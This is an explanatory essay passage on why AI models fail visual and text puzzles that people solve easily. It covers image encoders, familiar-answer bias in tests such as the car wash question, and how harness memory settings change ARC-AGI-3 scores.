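Memory can put either people or models at a disadvantage. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the solver has to match each verb to its subject. People lose track as more clauses are nested inside each other. In a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen that Lappin reviews, a large language model that had seen two example sentences did better than people on almost all such structures. In a long game,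 the model can be the one at a disadvantage, depending on its harness.

Until these differences shrink, the failures of other recent models probably predict whether a model will solve a puzzle better than a human solve rate does. For example, people found Elorian's questions about the shelf, the chains and the flag easy, but three models failed them. Those failures would have been better evidence of how a fourth model would do than the questions' ease for people.

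## Why do models misread pictures that people read at a glance?

When three models from different companies all answer that a taut chain is slack, the cause is probably something they share. All three receive a picture as lists of numbers. The lists may lack the detail needed to answer, or a model may fail to use detail that is there. A model may also read the picture correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. A wrong answer on its own doesn't show which of these happened.

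### From pixels to vectors

LLaVA-1.5, an openly published model from 2023, follows the usual steps in a simple form. The software first shrinks the picture to fit a square of 336 by 336 pixels, then cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch has 588 colour values, three per pixel. The encoder converts these into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, and adds a code for the patch's place in the square. It then updates every vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of brown pixels can come to represent part of a mug.

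A small network converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors and the question's tokens form one sequence, which the model uses to produce its answer. Newer models accept larger pictures and use more patches, but the companies behind the leading ones publish little about their encoders.

Shrinking a picture permanently removes detail. If a photograph 3,360 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, a mug 100 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across, which is less than one patch, and a wisp of steam 20 pixels wide shrinks to two.

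Training causes a less obvious loss of detail. LLaVA's vectors are longer than the lists of colour values they replace, so they have room for every pixel. But an encoder learns to preserve whatever helps with its training task, and LLaVA's learned by matching pictures with their captions. A caption may mention mugs and steam, but it seldom mentions how many mugs there are or that one stands slightly behind the others.

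Counting is difficult because a large mug covers several patches and identical mugs have similar vectors, so the number of mug-like vectors is not the number of mugs. Exact positions are difficult because the code gives only the patch's location, so the vector itself has to record where an edge lies inside the patch. Following a long thin line is difficult because it crosses dozens of patches, and the model has to connect the pieces correctly wherever two lines cross.

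### Rows of digits

A colour grid in the form of text avoids these losses, because the model receives the exact value of every cell. But the text has only one dimension. If software writes out a grid of width w row by row, the cell in row r and column c is item number

(r − 1)w + c.

In a grid 30 cells wide, the cell to the right is the next item and the cell below is 30 items later. A horizontal green line of five cells is 3 3 3 3 3. A vertical line of the same length is five 3s with 29 other digits between each 3 and the next. Commas and brackets can roughly double these distances, and they are longer still on the ARC-AGI-3 screen, which is 64 cells wide.

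A language model can relate any two tokens in a sequence directly, so the distance between them matters less than it does to a person tracing the rows with a finger. But the model still has to identify which tokens belong to the same column. This is harder if the tokenizer merges several digits into one token, because the columns then no longer line up. OpenAI reports that its tokenizer splits the ARC-AGI-3 grids into about one token per character, which avoids the problem.

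People, unlike models, find pictures easier to read than lists of digits. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by printing one colour-grid puzzle both as a picture and as nested lists of digits.

### Separating seeing from reasoning

If models fail such puzzles because they misread the pictures, a correct description should help them. Wang and colleagues tested this in two stages. First, a model described the pictures one at a time, so that it couldn't compare them and give away the rule. Then a model received the pictures with their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

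The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of line drawings shares a concept that a second group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what other combinations will do.

| Puzzle set | Model | Solved from pictures alone | Solved with its own descriptions |
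|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Because the same model did both jobs, Wang and colleagues attribute the gains solely to better perception. That conclusion is too strong, because the descriptions may also have made the rules easier to find. The instructions directed the model to features such as objects, colours and shapes, which the rules are about. Writing the descriptions also let the model do more working before it answered. A fair control would let the model write equally long notes in the one-stage version.

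A more convincing result came from giving GPT-4o's descriptions to LLaVA-1.5, which then solved 82.5% of the ACRE problems. GPT-4o alone solved 93%. Better descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently reason well enough for ACRE, though ACRE's rules are much simpler than those of a hard colour grid.

The researchers also read the models' working on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so later mistakes in the same task weren't counted. With pictures alone, 103 of 120 failures began with a misread picture. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced misreadings from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so total failures fell only from 44 to 37. Reasoning errors replaced about half of the misreadings that the descriptions prevented.

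Both models are now old, and neither reasons at length before answering. The experiment also can't directly explain official ARC scores. Wang and colleagues assume that most frontier models take these tests as pictures, but the ARC Prize Foundation gives the models tables of numbers.

### Three-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 picture questions of 22 kinds that need very little knowledge, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. In one, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

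Adults averaged 94.1% on the full test. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. A high score on such an exam is weak evidence of good vision, because the answer can often be worked out from the text alone. In a 2024 study that Chen and colleagues review, a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures.

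Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a shorter test of 20 questions in a 45-minute class period. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly, but their results contradict this. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by 20 points, so the three-year-olds trailed the six-year-olds by even more. All the children came from one school, and 20 points on this test is only four questions. The comparison with adults is much more reliable.

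These models date from late 2025, and newer ones have improved quickly on the pictures and videos of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, so the BabyVision scores are a poor guide to how models perform in December 2026. BabyVision is now more useful for comparing kinds of question. Gemini 3 Pro got 55% on patterns that rotate by a fixed rule, but only 20.5% on counting the blocks in a stack when some were hidden. Adults got every question of both kinds right.

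Chen and colleagues explain this with a "verbalization bottleneck". They propose that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. This explanation fits the difference between rotating patterns and hidden blocks. It also fits a training experiment in which a small model practised on 1,400 similar questions. The model's scores rose by about six points in three of the four question groups, but not in the one about following lines and paths.

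Other results from the same study fit this explanation less well. A large Qwen model that reasons at length scored 22.2%, against 19.5% for a version that answers directly. Nearly all of this advantage came from questions about fine differences between shapes, which should be especially hard to put into words. Chen and colleagues also tested image generators, which could draw the answer on the picture instead of describing it. The best got 18.3% of an adapted set right and none solved any mazes, so the need to use words can't be the only obstacle.

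In a design like LLaVA's, the picture's vectors stay in the sequence while the model writes, so it can use them again at any point instead of relying on a one-time translation. Visual detail may therefore be lost earlier, in the encoder, or the model may be bad at extracting exact shapes from the vectors.

### What longer reasoning can recover

Visual errors account for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text and symbols.

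There is a mathematical limit to what reasoning can do here. Let X be the picture, Z its vectors and R the model's written reasoning. The reasoning depends on the picture only through the vectors, so

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However long R becomes, it can't contain more information about the picture than Z does. If shrinking has removed the steam from a mug, the model can only guess from context, for example by assuming that fresh coffee steams.

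A model can miss the decisive moment in a video before it starts reasoning, because it usually receives the clip as a selection of still frames and the moment may fall between them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on video questions rose by 17.9 points when the limit was raised from 10 frames to 500. All four models compared did worst with 10 frames.

But lost detail can't explain most of the best models' remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam, because these models solve every family of questions some of the time. An encoder normally produces the same vectors each time it processes the same picture, so if a model answers correctly on one run, the vectors probably contained the necessary detail on the other runs too. A model might guess the number of mugs by luck, but it could hardly guess the colours of five letters in the right order. The best models therefore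 seem to have the information they need but use it unreliably.

More reasoning doesn't fix the problem. A model can check the sum of a column of numbers by another method, but when it checks a count of mugs, it goes back to the same vectors and may well misread them in the same way. Its first description is also in the text by then, and the model may continue from that instead of returning to the picture.

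The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports scores for eleven kinds of question at different effort settings. From medium to maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra improved on ten of the eleven, by an average of about nine points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about one point from medium to its highest tested setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained less than one. Even Astra's gain is small compared with the 40 points by which it trails people.

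More effort sometimes appeared to lower scores. Astra's score fell by 14 points from one effort setting to the next on questions about what had happened before a scene. The benchmark averages only about 47 questions of each kind, so chance could explain much of that drop.

The causes of failure suggest that longer reasoning can correct few of the errors. The researchers attributed 53% of the 8,573 failed answers on the benchmark to perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. Another 41% were errors about things the picture doesn't show directly, such as motives and hidden objects. But in about half of these, or 21% of all failures, the model overlooked a decisive visible cue. If those count as errors of perception, perception's share rises to about 74%.

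This figure is surprisingly high for a benchmark designed to test something else. Its reviewers had rejected questions that depended only on fine visual detail, including any that a sharp close-up would immediately answer.

### Zooming, cropping and code

The limit on reasoning applies to one fixed set of vectors, but a model with the right tools can go back to the original file and get new ones. If it crops a square 672 pixels wide from the photograph with the mugs and shrinks it to 336 pixels, the mug is 50 pixels across instead of 10 and covers more than three patches in each direction. The steam is then 10 pixels wide.

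Code can help even more with clean graphics. A short program can read the colours of all the cells in a picture of an ARC grid and list them exactly in a table, or measure the gap between two lines in pixels. Code is less useful for counting mugs in a cluttered photograph, because the program first needs a reliable way to recognise a mug.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested models with tools on 388 of its questions, running them in Claude Code and Codex, two programs in which a model can work on a picture in many steps. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%.

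Across four pairs of model and program, the number of failures fell from 944 to 759, and the kinds of error changed unevenly:

| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Treated things that overlap in the picture as lined up in depth | 102 | 101 |

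Zooming in on a photograph shows more detail but doesn't directly show depth, because a close-up of two overlapping objects is as flat as the original. People judge the distance between the objects from shadows, familiar sizes and years of moving among things. A model that hasn't learned to use such clues gains little from more pixels.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the Claude models also wrote more than ten times as much reasoning when they had them. But Opus 5.5 gained very little from a higher effort setting alone, so the second look probably mattered more than the extra reasoning. The second look also sometimes led models to abandon a correct first reading.

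### Games that arrive as text

The best models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence of how well they read images. According to OpenAI, the benchmark returned each frame to the model as text in July 2026, and the later runs presumably used the same format. Models received the exact value of each of 4,096 cells, while people had to recognise the objects on a screen.

It does show that rows of digits don't have to be a serious obstacle. To play well, a model has to find shapes, walls and moving objects in text where vertical neighbours are at least 64 characters apart, and the best models can now do this.

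If the models received no images, an image encoder can't have caused their scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Wang and colleagues' explanation may be right for puzzles shown as pictures, but these early failures would need a different one, such as weak exploration, poor memory between moves or trouble with the layout of the text.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only pictures of the screen, although it scored 30% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. The game has large, cleanly drawn figures on a regular grid. If the model misreads a screen and walks into a wall, the next screen shows that it hasn't moved, and it can try again.

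## Why can a small change to a familiar question mislead a model?

Models also get easy text-only questions wrong. Many of these questions look like a well-known kind of problem but differ in one detail that changes the answer. For example, the ice-cube question from SimpleBench looks like an exercise about averages, but the pan is hot, so the ice melts.

### The pull of the familiar answer

A language model first learns by predicting text. At each point in a training document, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

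In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, the wolf will eat it, and if he leaves the goat alone with the cabbage, the goat will eat that. He needs seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and takes the goat over again. The puzzle is more than a thousand years old, and its solution appears widely on the internet.

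Suppose the farmer has only a goat, and the boat holds them both. He only needs to take the goat across, which is the first step of the old solution. But in nearly all the versions a model has learned from, the farmer then returns alone. A model that writes the most likely continuation will add the return trip here too, perhaps to fetch a wolf that this puzzle doesn't include.

The wording of the new puzzle should make that continuation less likely, but training does little to teach the model this. Suppose that 1,000 training texts describe the first crossing, and that the farmer returns alone in 999 of them. A model that gives this continuation a probability of 99.9% whatever the puzzle says has an average penalty of about 0.008 at that point. A model that uses the puzzle's wording to predict all 1,000 texts correctly has a penalty of zero, which is only slightly lower. If half the texts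 had the easy version, using the wording would lower the penalty by 0.69, nearly 90 times as much.

Later training on problems with checkable answers counteracts the tendency to repeat a familiar solution, because the model gets no reward when that solution is wrong. A reasoning model can also check its solution against the question before it answers, though it doesn't always do so.

### Letters inside tokens

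Letter counting goes wrong for a different reason. A person counting the r's in "strawberry" can look at the letters. If the software splits the word into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", the number that the model receives for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model must have learned each token's spelling from its training text, for example from spelling lessons or dictionaries, and must then add the counts of one, zero and two.

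A model counting the letters in a word has a problem similar to that of a person counting the letters in a foreign word she has only heard. A wrong count is therefore weak evidence about the model's reasoning. If the user puts hyphens between the letters, each letter usually becomes its own token, which provides the missing spelling information. The model can also spell out the word before counting, or count with a line of code.

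The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" is so well known that a model may have memorised the answer "three". A misspelling such as "strawberrry", with four r's, is a better test because a model that has memorised the familiar answer will get it wrong.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports model errors on a question about a family, which hidden letters can't explain. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has four sisters, each brother has five.

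The researchers wrote four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers, and ran each at least 30 times with each of three sets of instructions. GPT-4o was right 64.9% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43.1%, while most other models scored below 20%. The most common wrong answer was the number of Alice's sisters, which is given in the question. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when those numbers were swapped.

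The models had almost no trouble with three control questions about the same kind of family: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last is the most informative because the models counted Alice among the girls but often left her out when asked how many sisters her brother has, even though both answers are the number of her sisters plus one. Adding that Alice is female, which the word "she" had already made clear, raised the average score.

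OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better, solving a harder question about cousins nearly every time while GPT-4o stayed below 20%. But on a question about overlapping circles of colleagues, its solve rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on one number in the question. Chance may explain part of that range, but not GPT-4's change from almost always wrong to almost always right.

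### New numbers and small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a similar test from 100 school maths problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
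|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The drops in scores on questions with new names and numbers may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge an objection by Desi Ivanova and colleagues, who found that these drops are not statistically significant if the analysis allows for the uncertainty in the original scores. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be chance. The drops in the last column are far too large to be explained this way.

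In one problem with an added clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. He still has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which the solver did have to subtract. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help.

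Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also expected that a pupil who really understood the maths wouldn't be so sensitive to a change of names, but they didn't measure this. The extra clauses might mislead people too. In conversation, people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether Oliver threw the small kiwis away.

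### Walk or drive?

These scores are for models from 2024. The most famous test of this kind in 2026 began with a February post on the social network Mastodon. The post's author wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), but the right answer is to drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

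In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper. With no other instructions, each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive", the right answer. When each model got ten more tries, five always chose it, 33 never did and 15 varied. Of these 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right.

Rapidata, a company that collects people's answers online, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". They did much better than the average model but worse than the seven best models. Some people probably pressed a button without thinking, whereas the models had to write a reason.

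The reasons models wrote weren't always sensible. Perplexity's model Sonar chose "drive" on the first test, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It made the same argument on the ten later tries but chose "walk" every time.

Opper sells tools that supply models with extra context, so it has an interest in showing that they fail without it, but anyone can repeat its simple test. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". Claude Opus 4.6 was right and its successor, Opus 4.7, was wrong. Each model answered only once, which is weak evidence. Grok 4, for example, answered "walk" this time after answering "drive" on all ten of its earlier tries.

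Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly in the poll, but it also identified the question as the "car wash test" and explained why models fail it. Because the question is now so well known, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model reasoned its way to it.

The text around the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in all 100 runs when given the question with a short reasoning procedure. With the same procedure inside a longer prompt for a commercial product, it did so in none of 20 runs with one version of that prompt and in six of 20 with another.

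### When there is no need for the car

A model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to such questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by also including questions without the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

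They first measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models had to answer immediately, without any working. The measure was

s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

which is positive if the model prefers to walk. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance. But in all seven models, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and was only lower:

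s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ,

with δ between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car made driving more likely, but the models treated it as one consideration to weigh against the short distance. Six of the seven preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance, mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its s was only 0.9, which its δ of −2.5 lowers to −1.6, leaving a 17% chance of choosing "walk".

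A familiar answer would also mislead a model this way in the river-crossing puzzle. The familiar parts of a question favour one answer and the changed detail favours another, so a model can detect the change and still give the familiar answer.

Li and colleagues then tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions. The questions in each pair differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp", and have opposite right answers. The table gives the share of answers that would be right if the hidden requirement applied.

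| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

A perfect solver would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. (The differences come from unrounded figures.) Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that always passed Wunderlich's test, never missed a requirement here but often applied one that wasn't there. The human result somewhat overstates how well people do, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most raters agreed.

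Questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination, were still the hardest when the researchers tested the models in July 2026. The models got 73% of them right, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

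A model can also identify the problem and still give the useless answer. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each contains numbers that seem to require a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time and GLM-5.1 27.1%.

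The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail. The scores also exclude cases where a model pointed out the problem but complied anyway, which GLM-5.1 did 44.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did 13.5% of the time. Counting these cases, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem 71% of the time and Claude 68%. Claude scored much higher because it declined to continue more often when it recognised the problem.

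Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary common sense but don't apply it. When asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, the models could often state it. But Wu and colleagues tested this on cases where the model had recognised the problem but complied, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where the model noticed nothing.

### The bat and the ball

People also give familiar-looking answers that are wrong. The best-known example comes from a 2005 paper by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

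Frederick reported that people did much better on the bat-and-ball question when it was changed to a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more than the bagel. The equation has the same form, and the bagel costs 12 cents. But an answer comes to mind less quickly with 37 and 13 than with $1.10 and $1.00, so people are more likely to work it out. New numbers can therefore change both people's and models' solve rates.

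Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on short questions about everyday cause and effect. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Yet GPT-5.2 had answered "walk" all ten times it was asked the car-wash question, so a single question is a poor measure of a model's common sense.

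In one question, a pot of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but both people and models tended to say that it gets warmer. When the soup was replaced with coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was replaced with stew.

A result below 1% can't come from guessing. Most people probably assumed that someone who turns on a stove near a pot of stew wants to heat the stew. That is natural when reading a story, even though it doesn't follow from the words, and it resembles the assumption that the small kiwis must matter.

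Inattention doesn't explain most of the errors either. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, and some defended their answer.

### No reasoning or quick reasoning?

Nezhurina et al. and Mirzadeh et al. regard sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign of weak reasoning, although Nezhurina et al. don't claim that the models are entirely unable to reason. Studdiford and Lupyan object that people would fail the same standard. They think people and models both answer everyday questions by matching them to familiar patterns, which is usually quick and effective.

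Their strongest evidence is how closely the models' errors match people's. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the preferences of gemma-4-12b, a small open model. But similar errors can have different causes. Models learn from text written by people, so they may have picked up the assumption about stew from it. The most accurate models also resembled people less, because they avoided many human mistakes.

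Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the model components that pass information between tokens. Some respond mainly to details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of someone. Others respond mainly to the relation itself, such as north or south. Switching off the first group reduced the models' match with people much more than switching off the second. This is partly expected, since only components that respond to such details can reproduce errors that depend on them. The experiment can't show how people's brains arrive at the same answers.

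The strong form of the claim that models don't reason is hard to defend. o1-preview solved the question about cousins almost every time, and the best late-2026 model in the tests by Kelly and colleagues got every variant right on every run in 92% of question families. If sensitivity to wording were a fixed limit of language models, newer ones should not have improved so much. But the paired questions show that many models from the first half of 2026 still applied requirements unreliably, even when they had room to reason.

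An experiment that varies thinking time could separate the two explanations. Errors that come from quick reasoning should mostly disappear when people and models have longer to think, but more time should help little if a solver can't represent the structure of the problem. Researchers would need to give both groups the same new pairs of questions twice, first requiring an immediate answer and then allowing several minutes or lengthy written reasoning.

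The evidence on this is mixed. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, which changed the difference between the models' answers to the paired questions by at most about one percentage point. However, some of these models already reason before they answer, so the instruction may have added little. Among people, the second group's repeated errors show that seeing a question again isn't enough, but nobody had told that group they were wrong or asked them to take longer.

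Researchers could also test whether familiarity causes the errors by changing one detail in a famous puzzle and in an equally hard puzzle that nobody has seen before. If solvers fail only the altered famous puzzle, the old answer is misleading them. If they fail both equally often, they probably have trouble with the problem itself.

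## How much of a low score comes from the test set-up?

A solver may fail a puzzle it is able to do because it forgot something, misunderstood the controls or ran out of room for its answer. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does under given conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a slip, whereas someone who has never learned Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence under any conditions.

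Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish what a subject knows from how it performs on a test. The paper borrows two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. So they do expect things to fall, but their poor hand control hides it. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

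In both cases the researchers removed an obstacle and tested again. They found that the babies had the ability and that the chimpanzee, as far as anyone could tell, did not. Firestone suggests three ways of doing this with machines: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

A helpful set-up can also raise performance above competence. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made, but it can't learn a new game.

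People's scores may also understate their ability, since someone who quit a game after six minutes might have been able to finish it. Overstating human ability is also common, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. Comparing a model's actual score with the 100% that a panel of people achieved collectively comes close to this.

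### Playing without remembering why

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still received a record of its moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

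The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds about 42 screens. It covers fewer moves than that when moves set off animations, which use extra screens. People take around 50 moves to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, and a model that needed as many would have lost its first view of the level before it finished.

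OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and it used compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, largely because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move.

OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is on the public games, while the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is on the harder semi-private ones. News coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores. If Sol's new score fell from the public to the semi-private games in the same proportion as its old one, it would be about 22%, still below Opus 5. This estimate is rough because better memory might help more, or less, on harder games.

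### Nearly all of the shortfall, or under a third

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's own company designed, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. The table shows how much of the gap to 100% disappears with the Provider Adapter.

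| Model | Games | Standard | Provider's settings | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

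The Sol figures are OpenAI's own, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize. For the last three models, the standard scores come from Faisal and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name a harness. The higher scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match Faisal's provider-setting scores, so the 97.7% for Fable is presumably a provider-setting score too.

Forgetting therefore explains less than a third of Sol's shortfall but nearly all of Astra's. The settings help a great deal when a model can work out a game but then loses track, and only a little when it can't work out the game.

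At the same effort setting, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two harnesses ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to just over 80 at low effort. More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness, presumably because the model could use it to reconstruct what it had forgotten, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that in ARC Prize's results Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. This complicates OpenAI's explanation. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, that run had none to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

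OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave only the higher figure and said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many reports then compared 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which Constantin rightly calls a comparison of two different tests. (Her own outlet had made it too.)

The new model accounts for more than half of that 92-point rise whether the model or the settings are changed first, so Constantin's title is an overstatement. Changing the model first, with the Standard harness throughout, raises the score by about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter then adds 37. Changing the settings first raises Sol's score to perhaps 22%, by the rough estimate above, so the settings add about 15 points and the new model about 77. There is no single correct split, because how much better memory helps depends on the model.

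### The case for a bare harness

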